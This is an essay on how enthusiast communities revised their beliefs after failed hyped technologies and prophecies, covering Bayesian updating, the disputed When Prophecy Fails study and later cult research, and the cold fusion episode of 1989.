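# How enthusiast communities changed their minds when hyped technologies failed, and what AI forecasters can learn

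## What it means to update on a failure

An enthusiast community is a group of people who follow a technology, discuss it together and hope it will work, whether or not they build it. Sometimes it does work, as it did for the home-computer clubs of the 1970s. When it fails in public, each member has to decide how much to keep believing, and good records of those decisions survive for a few famous failures. Those records matter to people who forecast the progress and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these forecasters have failed predictions of their own to explain, although a large share of those predictions underestimated how fast AI would advance.

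Cold fusion is one of four cases that come up repeatedly. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that a table-top cell of palladium and heavy water produced more heat than chemistry could explain, and they attributed the excess to nuclear fusion. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed within months, and mainstream physics dropped the claim, though a small field still pursues it.

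Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, promised comprehensive blood tests using a few drops from a fingertip. In *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2018) alleged that the company's analyser could complete only a small number of tests. A jury later convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

The EmDrive, which the British engineer Roger Shawyer proposed around 2001, was a closed metal cavity full of microwaves, meant to push a spacecraft without expelling propellant. Several laboratories reported a tiny thrust, but a team in Dresden built a better balance and found none in 2021.

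In July 2023 a group in South Korea posted papers claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, carried electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Other laboratories tried to make it within days, and by mid-August most physicists had concluded that LK-99 was not a superconductor and that impurities explained its odd behaviour.

The enthusiasts in these cases include working chemists as well as hobbyists on forums. The term excludes laboratories that repeat an experiment only to check it, and sceptics who regularly argue on the same forums. Theranos fits the idea of an enthusiast community least well, because many of its investors and patients had high hopes for it but never talked to one another.

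### One failed replication, then five

To update is to change how probable one thinks a claim is, in response to evidence. A disconfirmation is an outcome that the claim made improbable and that therefore counts against it. How much it counts is a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) sets it out, is then a single multiplication:

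posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose someone gives a new device a 20% chance of being real, and a laboratory tries to replicate it and fails. Good laboratories sometimes make mistakes, so the probability of a failure is 0.3 even if the device works. If it doesn't work, the probability is 0.95, because 5% of laboratories fool themselves into reporting a success. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.95, or about 0.32. A 20% probability is odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 0.32 gives new odds of 0.079. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability of about 7%. Each further failure multiplies the odds by 0.32 again, so the probability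 is 2.4% after two failures and 0.08% after five.

Now the believers reply that the recipe is finicky. This is an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that explains how a test could fail even if the main claim is true. If the recipe really is finicky, most honest attempts will fail even with a working device, so the probability of failure given a working device rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.8 / 0.95, or 0.84, so a failure is almost no evidence against the device. One failure leaves confidence at about 17%, and five leave it at about 10%.

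There is nothing irrational in this, as Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues at length. In his simplest case a failure rules out only a combination, here "the device works and the published recipe is enough to make it". Write h for the device working and a for the recipe being enough. Confidence after the failure is then

P(h | failure) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h))

Suppose two people both think that, if a device works, there is an even chance that the recipe for it is complete. After a failed replication, an enthusiast who was 90% confident that the device works drops to 82%, and an onlooker who was 20% confident drops to 11%. Both have halved their odds (from 9 to 4.5 and from 0.25 to 0.125), so the enthusiast has updated as much as the onlooker, despite looking stubborn. Their remaining disagreement comes entirely from what they believed before the experiment.

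Multiplying the odds for each failure in turn assumes that the failures are independent of each other, both if the device works and if it doesn't. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a medical example using Marfan's syndrome, a disease of connective tissue that affects about one person in 15,000. Certain eye problems multiply the odds of having it by 10, and an unusually long grip around the wrist multiplies them by 9, so a person with both signs has a chance of roughly 0.6%. That figure is right only if having one sign does not make the other more likely, both among people with the syndrome and among people without it.

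Laboratories rushing to copy a sensational result often violate this condition. They may all work from the same incomplete preprint or buy powder from the same supplier. If five laboratories share a mistake that guarantees they all get the same result, their five failures count as one, and confidence stays at 7%. Uncertainty about the recipe also makes the results dependent. Someone who thinks a working device is equally likely to have a plain recipe or a finicky one ends at 5% after five failures, compared with 1.6% if they treated the failures as independent. If the device works, the early failures are evidence that its recipe is finicky, which makes the later failures less surprising.

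| Assumption about a working device | After one failure | After five failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replications fail 30% of the time | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| Replications fail 80% of the time (finicky recipe) | 17.4% | 9.6% |
| Even chance of either | 12.6% | 5.1% |
| 30%, but all five laboratories share one mistake | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Each row is a belief trajectory, the path of someone's confidence in a claim over time. All start at 20%, and none goes up.

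### Persistence and moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success or failure after the result is in. The table shows why this is hard to catch. Two people may both be at 17% after the first failure, even though one wrote down beforehand that the recipe looked finicky and most attempts would fail, while the other expected most attempts to succeed and learned that the recipe was finicky only when attempts failed. Because their estimates now match, the only way to tell them apart is to check when each made their statements.

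An excuse that comes up only after the test may still be valid, because people do overlook real possibilities. The honest way to account for it is to estimate the weight it would have deserved before the test. Someone who would have given it an even chance belongs in the table's third row, at 12.6%, and the excuse only partly reduces how much the failure should lower their confidence.

Successes give a second check. If replications of a working device fail 30% of the time, one apparent success has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.05, or 14. If the recipe is finicky and they fail 80% of the time, the ratio is only 0.2 / 0.05, or 4, because self-deception accounts for a larger share of apparent successes. After one success and five failures, using the plain-recipe numbers throughout puts the probability that the device works at about 1%, and using the finicky numbers throughout puts it at about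 30%. Using the finicky numbers for the failures and the plain ones for the success puts it at about 60%, three times what it was before any of the six experiments. People don't do this calculation consciously, but treating the success as strong evidence while excusing the failures as teething trouble has the same effect.

If an excuse raises the chance that a working device fails from 0.8 to 0.95, the same as for a device that doesn't work, the likelihood ratio is 1. No number of failures will then change the believer's mind.

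An excuse's timing and consistency can expose it as bad, but they do little to show that it is good. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) offered a test for good ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he judged whole research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. He thought refusing to give up the core was normal in good science, and he judged a programme by its adjustments. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that would not be expected from its predecessor or its rivals, and if some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep turning out false.

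Gershman's best illustration is the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by supposing an unseen planet. Observers found Neptune within a year or so. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by supposing another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the oddity without it. Le Verrier died believing in Vulcan. He had used the same method both times, and when he proposed the planets, nobody could have told from the form of his explanations which one was right.

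The test separates two ways of saying that the device's recipe is finicky. "It only works if you cool the sample slowly" is a new prediction, since laboratories that cool slowly should now mostly succeed. If they fail too, the sharp ratio of 0.32 applies again and confidence falls fast. "It needs a skilled hand", with no explanation of what the skill is, excuses the failure without predicting anything new.

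Sceptics need auxiliary hypotheses as well, and the same test applies to them. White, March and colleagues, in *Measurement of Impulsive Thrust from a Closed Radio Frequency Cavity in Vacuum*, reported thrust from an EmDrive-type cavity at NASA's Johnson Space Center. They had run a separate null test to look for mundane causes and had identified none. Doubters had to suppose an error that the team had missed. That supposition made a prediction, namely that the thrust would vanish on a balance immune to the error, and the Dresden team built one. They changed how the thruster hung, to remove most of the drift from heating, and powered it from its own battery pack. *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* (2021) reports no thrust over a wide band of frequencies, which excludes the earlier results by a factor of at least 100. (Martin Tajmar,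 who led the work, had claimed a factor of 1,000 a few months before, in *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* (2021). The paper's lower figure is the safer one.)

The weakness of Lakatos's test is that it has no deadline. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, and astronomers detected no such shift until 1838. For nearly three centuries his followers had to say that the effect was too small to see, and they were right. A rule of quitting after fifty years without a confirmed prediction would have been wrong about that one claim, though Copernican astronomy had plenty of other successes in the meantime, unlike cold fusion and the EmDrive.

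### What the arithmetic leaves out

Bayes' rule has no term for what a person loses by being wrong. An identity commitment is a stake in a belief, such as a job, reputation, money or friendships, that makes the belief hard to give up whatever the evidence. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that such stakes are central to how people update, and that belief change works more like a "psychological immune system" for the self than like Bayesian inference.

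Gershman is more charitable. He discusses an experiment in which Eil and Rao told people how they ranked on intelligence and looks. The subjects took good news roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes and discounted bad news, which Gershman says could be reasonable if they doubted that the low rankings came from a fair source. In his own group's experiment, people searched two mines for gold. Some knew that a bandit sometimes replaced gold with rocks, and others that a tycoon sometimes replaced rocks with gold. People gave more weight to bad results with the tycoon than with the bandit, as the Bayesian account predicts, but they also showed a general optimism that the account does not need. Eil and Rao also found that subjects who thought they ranked near the bottom would pay to avoid learning their true rank, which distrust of the rankings alone does not explain. Gershman leaves open whether people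 are rational in the way his model allows.

Since motives are hard to see, it helps to score the forecasts themselves. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, so about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of poor calibration from 85 forecasts of rain. When the stated probability was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecaster did know something, because rain became steadily more frequent as the stated probability rose, but the probabilities were too extreme.

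Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score that now carries his name. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. (Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his numbers are twice as large and run up to 2.) The score encourages honesty because forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe.

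Suppose four of five new technologies fail and one works. On the Brier score, where lower is better, an enthusiast who gave each a 90% chance of working scores (4 × 0.81 + 0.01) / 5, or 0.65. A hardened sceptic who gave each 5% scores (4 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 5, or about 0.18. Someone who gave each 20%, the true success rate, beats them both with 0.16, despite being unable to tell the technologies apart. But if only the four failures are counted, the sceptic beats the 20% forecaster by 0.0025 to 0.04. Cold fusion, Theranos, the EmDrive and LK-99 were chosen because they failed, so they cannot show whether doubting everything is a good policy.

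### Finding out what people believed

This assumes that somebody wrote the probabilities down, and enthusiasts rarely do. Researchers have to infer beliefs from other sources, each of which distorts them in its own way. Forum posts come from people who like posting, and they record what those people were willing to say in front of friends. Prediction markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so their prices can be read as probabilities. But the prices reflect the views of people with money in the market, and the rules for settling a contract may define the event as something other than whether the device works. Scientific papers lag months behind their authors' opinions, and a researcher with a grant to finish may publish on a subject after losing faith in it. Memoirs are written after the outcome is known, which can distort how people remember their earlier beliefs.

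All four share a worse defect, which is that people who leave stop producing them. This leads to survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the people or groups that remain visible. It can reverse the apparent direction of a change. Suppose that in a forum of 100 people, 80 give a device a 40% chance of success and 20 give it 90%, for an average of 50%. After the device fails, the 80 drop to 5%, lose interest and leave, while the 20 stay at 90%. Someone who reads the forum the next month finds an average confidence of 90% and may conclude that failure strengthened the community's faith, although the average among the original 100 has fallen to 22%.

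Counting every departure as a change of mind would overstate how many people updated. Some people leave because they are bored or busy, or because the forum has become unpleasant, but still believe in the technology. The best evidence comes from following a fixed list of people, drawn up before the failure, and asking those who went quiet what they think now.

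## Groups whose prophecies failed: what the field studies found

Most talk of believers "doubling down" after a failure goes back to one book about one small group, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she reported messages that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Both had been Christian missionaries before they took up the occult.

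The psychologists wanted to test their prediction that deeply committed believers would believe more strongly after an undeniable failure and try harder to win converts, because each new convert would make the belief seem more likely to be right. A year later, Festinger published a general theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with the facts.

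*When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) tests the prediction on another group, after explaining that it applies only if five conditions are met. The believers must be deeply convinced, and the belief must affect how they act. They must have done things because of it that they can't easily undo, which is close to having an identity commitment. The prophecy must be specific enough to fail, the evidence that it failed must be undeniable, and the believers must have one another's support.

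Festinger, Riecken, Schachter and several paid observers joined Martin's group, posing as believers, and some of them waited with her for the saucers. By their account, Martin sent everyone out to the back garden several times to meet saucers that never came, and some people gave up and left. Early on December 21 she said she had received a message, later known as the Christmas message, that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. The believers had turned most reporters away, but they now contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in the hope of a late landing. Festinger's team concluded that failure had made the group evangelical, and suggested that the same might have happened to the first Christians after the crucifixion.

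### What the researchers' own notes show

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes nearly all of this. He used magazines from the period and Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a box of notes and transcripts that had recently become public.

He first argues that the group was recruiting long before the flood failed to arrive. In May 1954 Martin wrote down a message telling her to "spread the news, tell the story". She sent her messages to anyone who seemed interested, and Charles Laughead wrote about one in a flying-saucer magazine the same month. The magazine *Roundhouse* published Laughead's August announcement in September and a sequel in October, although Festinger's team reported that apparently none of the announcement's more than fifty recipients had published it. Martin also preached to local high-school students, and clashed with the police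 and parents over it.

Some of Kelly's evidence comes from the last days before the predicted flood, and it is weaker. On December 18 Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", but the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so his team could count this as a reaction to failure. Kelly replies that the team judged similar events differently to suit themselves. When a salesman of cemetery plots called in early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him, and the team treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. When an air force sergeant got a similar lecture on the 18th, they treated it as a sign of greater effort to win converts. Both accounts agree that the group changed how it treated reporters. But Laughead had been sending out press releases in August, so the calls to the press on December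 21 look more like a return to old habits.

The group thought Riecken was spiritually important and called him Brother Henry. Shortly before the predicted flood, Martin told him that he was "the favorite son of the Most God". On the night itself, Martin first produced a message to explain why nobody had come. Riecken called it "pretty dense" and walked out of the house, and Laughead followed him. Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything for his beliefs and "can't afford to doubt", which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened at once and started writing the Christmas message.

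Kelly concludes that Riecken drove the whole sequence, which goes a little further than the notes do. Riecken did write that he had "precipitated" something, but he meant the scene inside the house after he walked out. Martin had also already tried to explain the failure before he intervened. His intervention put pressure on her to find a better excuse, which was then endorsed by a man she thought was close to God.

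Other observers had been strengthening the group's belief for weeks. Elizabeth Williams told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man saving her from a flood, and she emphasized the flood when she saw how well it was received. Martin treated the arrival of Williams and another observer as independent confirmation of the prophecy, which would have been reasonable if the dream had been real and unprompted. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on Kelly's paper, puts the researchers and their paid observers at a third of the group's membership, so much of the social support that the theory requires came from people who did not believe the prophecy.

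Third, Kelly argues that the belief did not last. When the observer Marsh Ray visited on Christmas Day, he found no leadership and no recruiting. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a saucer magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Martin went on channelling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra. Her followers filled twenty-four volumes with her teachings, and Kelly finds no defence of the flood prophecy or the Christmas message in them.

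Kelly calls this a recantation, which overstates it. Someone who says she never expected a saucer is revising her earlier prediction, and Laughead's remark about spirits is an added explanation that no observation could test. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads ever formally recanted. In May 1955 they were waiting for another saucer, this time on the word of a rival medium. Kelly does establish that the group dissolved and that its leading members stopped promoting the prophecy, though their belief in messages from space survived intact.

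He has a good reason for not counting that belief. Festinger's team had used the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in the 1840s, as a historical example. They counted Miller's prophecy as disconfirmed, but not Christianity itself. By the same standard, only the flood and the message that replaced it should count in Martin's case.

Festinger's two books also give different accounts of how many people believed. In 1956 he and his co-authors counted 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, where the Laugheads lived. They classed eight as heavily committed, seven as somewhat doubtful and eighteen as hardly members at all. In 1957 Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 who "believed completely". In a passage that Bunk reproduces in *It's One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*, Festinger reported unwavering conviction among "those persons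 who had met the disconfirmation together". That description leaves out anyone who had given up and gone home, so it is weak evidence of how the membership as a whole reacted.

### Looking for the same thing elsewhere

In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden made the first attempt to repeat the finding, studying a Pentecostal congregation whose prophet, "Mrs. Shepard", seemed to have foretold a nuclear attack. According to Balch and colleagues, 135 people went into fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days until she told them to come out. They said that God had been testing their faith, and they still thought war was imminent. They made no attempt to win converts, although they had plenty of chances. Kelly cites this study as showing neither lasting conviction nor recruiting, but Balch and colleagues report that conviction did last, as does Melton (1985) in *Spiritualization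 and Reaffirmation*. So the study supported Festinger's hypothesis about belief, at least for the weeks after the failure, but contradicted his hypothesis about recruiting.

Research on the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have expected the end of the world more than once, also counts against the recruiting claim. Kelly reports that Joseph Zygmunt (1970) found less recruiting after failed predictions, and that Richard Singelenberg (1989) found similar damage among Dutch Witnesses after the predicted date of 1975 passed.

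The closest match to Martin's group was a small Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana. Its leader, the chiropractor Leland Jensen, announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980, and about 150 people in four states planned to be in shelters by then. Balch and his students joined the sect's activities about a month beforehand, with Jensen's permission, and spent that evening in the shelters. They judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions. Jensen had written that a religion unable to name the day and the hour "lacks Divine Guidance". Members had built shelters they couldn't afford, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him.

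Nothing happened at 5:55, and hardly anyone mentioned it. Some people slipped out through the unfinished door. Later a group went to a restaurant and ate mostly in silence. Conviction and recruiting both fell. Some members took several months to admit to the researchers how badly the evening had shaken them, so interviews from the first week would have made the sect look calmer than it was.

Jensen set a new date of May 7. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) counts twenty dates between 1980 and 1995, the last eighteen of them set by Jensen's lieutenant, Neal Chase. The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have predicted. After each failure they sent out press releases, including to the Vatican and the United Nations, and urged members to recruit. They explained the failures with at least seven kinds of excuse. Chase had predicted that a nuclear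 bomb would destroy New York on November 29, 1992. When terrorists set off an ordinary bomb at the World Trade Center three months later, he found a "season" of three months in the Book of Daniel and announced that he had been right. By October 1994, after several more failures, he was claiming "a 100 percent track record".

Most ordinary members had started attaching disclaimers to the predictions years before the leaders did, and they got on with their lives while remaining loyal to Jensen and the faith. The leaders adapted too. By the second prediction, that Halley's comet would hit the Earth in 1986, Jensen no longer asked anyone to maintain a shelter. In the 1990s the predicted disasters shrank from global war to disasters affecting single cities, and from 1993 the leaders hedged in advance. Balch's team thinks that each failure hurt less because the members had staked less on it. Festinger's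 theory explains little about groups that learn to expect disappointment.

### Whether failed groups survive

A group can stop recruiting after a failed prophecy and still survive, and for decades the standard view among scholars of religion was that most groups survive. Melton put this most strongly, writing that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails". He meant that a prediction is only one part of a wider system of belief and friendship, so members can reinterpret it without giving up the rest. They usually decide that the event happened, but invisibly. On October 22, 1844, one of several dates on which Millerites expected Christ to return, a group of them waited all day in Hiram Edson's barn. Edson decided soon afterwards that Christ had fulfilled the prophecy by entering the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventists descend from the people who agreed with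 him.

Melton's account of the English prophet Joanna Southcott shows why believers tend to settle on the claim that a failed prophecy was fulfilled invisibly. In 1814, aged 64, she announced that she would bear a miraculous son, and several doctors agreed that she was pregnant. No child came, and she died soon afterwards. A follower, George Turner, saved the prophecy by explaining that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. He then ruined his standing by predicting the child's return in 1820. The believers who remained followed John Wroe, who set no date.

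Melton rejected the idea that a failed prophecy leads a group to recruit. Forty years before Kelly, he pointed out that Martin's group had sought press attention before the flood date as well as after it. In a 1999 review, Lorne Dawson warned against relying on a group with so many undercover researchers in it, but still concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy.

Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (dated 2023 but published in 2025) that survivorship bias distorts the literature both reviewers relied on, because groups that still exist are easier to study. Suppose that 100 groups have a prophecy fail and 80 of them dissolve within a year. Historians later write up half of the 20 survivors but only one in twenty of the dissolved groups, which left no members to interview and few papers. The literature then records ten survivals and four deaths, so even a careful reviewer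 would conclude that about 70% of groups survive, when the true figure is 20%.

Even when Kelly sets the missing groups aside and looks only at the published case studies, he finds that the most common outcome is the group's demise. Some supposed survivors had in fact dissolved. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group, which broke up almost at once. Of Melton's five examples of survival, by Kelly's count, two fell apart immediately, one lost a large part of its membership, and the fate of one can't be checked. Dawson listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, although it was already defunct according to the source he used.

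The correction looks right, but "fatal" also implies that the failure killed the group, and testing that would take a comparison with similar groups whose prophecies didn't fail or who never made any. Kelly himself cites the historian Greg Eghigian, who found that local flying-saucer clubs of the period came and went quickly, some within a few months. Martin's group might well have dissolved by the end of 1955 even if it had never predicted a flood. Festinger's team blamed the collapse on other pressures. Martin fled Illinois under threat of confinement in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. We can't tell from one group how much of the collapse was due to these pressures rather than the failed prophecy.

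Martin's and Jensen's groups are the best cases for estimating how often groups survive a failed prophecy, because they are the only ones researchers chose before the outcome was known. Martin's group dissolved. Jensen's lost its Wyoming and Arkansas branches after 1980 but gained new ones in Minnesota and Wisconsin, and in 1994 it still had 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere.

Kelly also found that groups that take their predictions from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than groups that depend on a leader's private revelations, claims to divinity or psychic powers. Gershman's formula for dividing the blame between a belief and its auxiliary hypothesis suggests a reason. Suppose a follower is 95% sure of the Bible and thinks there is a 60% chance that the preacher has read it correctly. A failed date still leaves her 88% sure of the Bible.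 When the source is a leader's private revelation, there is little room for a misreading. If a follower is 95% sure of the revelation and gives the leader a 95% chance of passing it on correctly, a failed date leaves her 49% sure of it.

The Missoula leaders seem to have understood this. Chase insisted that he and Jensen could not be false prophets because they only interpreted what was already in the Bible. But groups built on scripture have other advantages that could explain the difference, such as a larger pool of potential recruits who already accept the book.

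### How much of the theory is left

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focused narrowly on recruiting and might have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the failure. He also thought the study's flaws did less damage to cognitive dissonance theory than Kelly supposes. In *Prophecy and Dissonance*, Stone (2009) had similarly complained that earlier scholars reduced Festinger's whole argument to whether disappointed believers recruit.

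Defenders of the theory can also point out that it applies only under certain conditions. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), note that Festinger never predicted that belief would always intensify after a failure, or that any increase would last. They rely more on laboratory experiments than on Martin's group. This is only a partial defence of the book, because Jensen's sect met all five conditions and its conviction still fell. A surge of belief that fades within weeks also can't explain the rise of Christianity, as Festinger's team hoped it might.

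The oddest defence of the theory is that the psychologists fit it better than the cult did. On this view, they made a bold public prediction, got a poor result, reinterpreted it and converted a whole discipline. Kelly comes close to saying this when he remarks that what persevered was the team's determination to publish. But if he is right that they knew their central claims were false, they were misleading others, not holding on to a sincere belief after it had failed. He has strong evidence that they left out inconvenient facts and hid their own interference, but much thinner evidence about what they privately thought, and at one point he concedes that "history is silent" on whether they still believed the theory. They also never faced the undeniable failure that the theory requires, since a determined author can always argue about whether recruiting went up.

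Very little field evidence now supports the expectation that enthusiasts will become more convinced and start evangelising when a hyped technology fails. Jensen's sect is a better guide than Martin's group because researchers arrived before the first predicted date and kept returning for sixteen years. Most members quietly reduced their commitment, while two men whose names were on the predictions issued statements of total confidence. Someone who read only the press releases would have thought the sect's faith was growing. A founder's announcements and a forum's most prolific posters can mislead in the same way.

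It also matters which belief the observer asks about. Martin's followers gave up a date, but many of them still believed in the aliens, and someone can likewise give up on one device while remaining sure that the field behind it is sound. One difference makes it easier for technology enthusiasts to keep believing than it was for the people in the shelters. Everyone in Missoula knew at 5:56 on April 29 that the prediction had failed, whereas a laboratory that can't reproduce a device has shown only that its own attempt didn't work, and someone can always try again.

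## Cold fusion: who left, who stayed and how the claim changed

Cold fusion researchers have kept trying for 37 years, and they still hold conferences and win grants. Their argument with outsiders is good evidence of how a claim changes when its supporters won't drop it.

### Eight months in 1989

On 23 March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann showed reporters in Salt Lake City a small glass cell. In such cells, an electric current ran through heavy water, which contains the heavier hydrogen isotope deuterium, and drove the deuterium into a palladium electrode. The two chemists claimed that deuterium nuclei packed into the metal were fusing. Pons said the best cell gave off 4.5 watts for 1 watt of electricity (McAllister 1992, *Competition Among Scientific Disciplines in Cold Nuclear Fusion Research*). The pair also reported that one cell had melted part of its electrode and wrecked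 the fume cupboard it stood in.

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, so the heat Pons and Fleischmann claimed should have come with a lethal number of neutrons. They reported roughly a billionth of the number expected. On the evening of the press conference, a nuclear physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) told his colleague David Goodstein that if Pons and Fleischmann were right, "they'd both be dead". Goodstein, who had old friends on both sides, wrote about the affair in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* (1994).

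The University of Utah wanted to secure the patents before Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, could publish similar work, so the announcement came without full instructions for repeating the experiment. Fleischmann had wanted another year, according to *Demarcating Science* (Pownall, 2009), a master's thesis that treats cold fusion as real. Scientists replayed videotape of the press conference and estimated the size of the cell by comparing it with Pons's wrist, but that cell was a new design that Pons and Fleischmann hadn't tested yet.

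Other laboratories reported results within weeks. On 10 April a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat and another at Georgia Tech reported neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim three days later because its neutron detectors gave false readings when they got warm. Labinger and Weininger (2005) report in *Controversy in Chemistry* that about 7,000 chemists, most of them enthusiastic, came to a special session of the American Chemical Society that month. On 18 April Francesco Scaramuzzi, an old friend of Goodstein's who ran a small laboratory near Rome, announced bursts of neutrons from titanium shavings in deuterium gas.

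At the American Physical Society meeting in Baltimore on 1 May, the Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis reported that his group could find no excess heat. He showed how a thermometer in a hot spot of an unstirred cell could make it look as if there were some. His colleague Steven Koonin, a theorist, blamed "the incompetence and delusion of Pons and Fleischmann". Eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the claim dead.

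Goodstein thought the matter was over, for practical purposes, after those five weeks. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue that mainstream scientists kept paying attention for much longer. Messinger and Metzler belong to a team with a US government grant to study cold fusion, and Price is a philosopher who has defended the field for years. In October 1989 the US National Science Foundation and an electricity industry institute held a meeting of sceptics and advocates in Washington. Its two chairmen announced that artefacts and errors could not explain the reported effects. The physicist Edward Teller called for more work, "primarily for the sake of pure science".

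In its final report on 8 November, a panel appointed by the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source and recommended against special funding, but it was sympathetic to modest support for well-designed experiments. Its co-chairman Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize in physics, had threatened to resign unless his colleagues added a preamble. In it he observed that a good experiment that finds nothing "can be discounted as merely not working for unknown reasons". If every failure can be discounted this way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of failures counts as evidence against the claim.

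### How many people stayed

Utah opened a National Cold Fusion Institute in August 1989 and closed it in June 1991. By then Pons and Fleischmann had left the state. They kept working in a laboratory that a Toyota subsidiary built for them in Nice, and neither retracted the claim.

For the size of the wider community, the best series is a count of publications. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, took a bibliography that the chemist Dieter Britz maintained and counted 1,309 items from 1989 to 2001. The number of authors rose and fell almost in step with the number of papers. Attendance at the field's own conferences followed a different path:

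| Year | Publications | People at the field's conference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | 246 | none held in the main series |
| 1990 | 320 | over 200 (Salt Lake City) |
| 1991 | 177 | |
| 1992 | 96 | over 300 (Nagoya) |
| 1993 | 96 | 250 (Maui) |
| 1995 | 54 | |
| 1998 | 53 | about 200 (Vancouver) |
| 2001 | 20 | |

Publications fell by 94% from their peak, while conference attendance in 1998 was about what it had been in 1990. Much of the difference arises because Britz's bibliography consists almost entirely of journal articles, and by 1993 most journals were turning cold fusion papers away. Researchers presented more than 150 papers at Maui that December, but the bibliography lists only 96 items for the whole year. The early publication totals also include sceptics who published a negative result and moved on. The conference figures are therefore closer to a count of those who remained,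 since the publication figures mostly track how much attention other scientists gave the field.

A reasonable guess is that several thousand scientists took an interest in the spring of 1989, hundreds of laboratories ran experiments, and 200 to 300 people kept attending conferences through the 1990s. If the 7,000 chemists at the April session represent everyone who was interested, the group that kept attending was 3% or 4% as large. But most of those chemists had never committed themselves to anything, and some of the later attendees were newcomers. About 200 of the people at the Nagoya conference were Japanese.

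These figures don't track the same people over time, so they can't show why anyone left. Goodstein noticed that laboratories with positive results held press conferences, while those with negative results generally dropped the subject quietly. A journalist who attended the 1998 conference in Vancouver found that almost everyone there was a man over 50, and concluded that younger researchers had left years earlier to protect their careers. If he was right, some of them may still have believed in cold fusion when they left.

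Ackermann compares cold fusion with polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists but turned out to be contaminated ordinary water. The polywater literature peaked at 132 publications in 1970 and stopped completely after 1974, which shows how unusual it was for anyone to stay with cold fusion.

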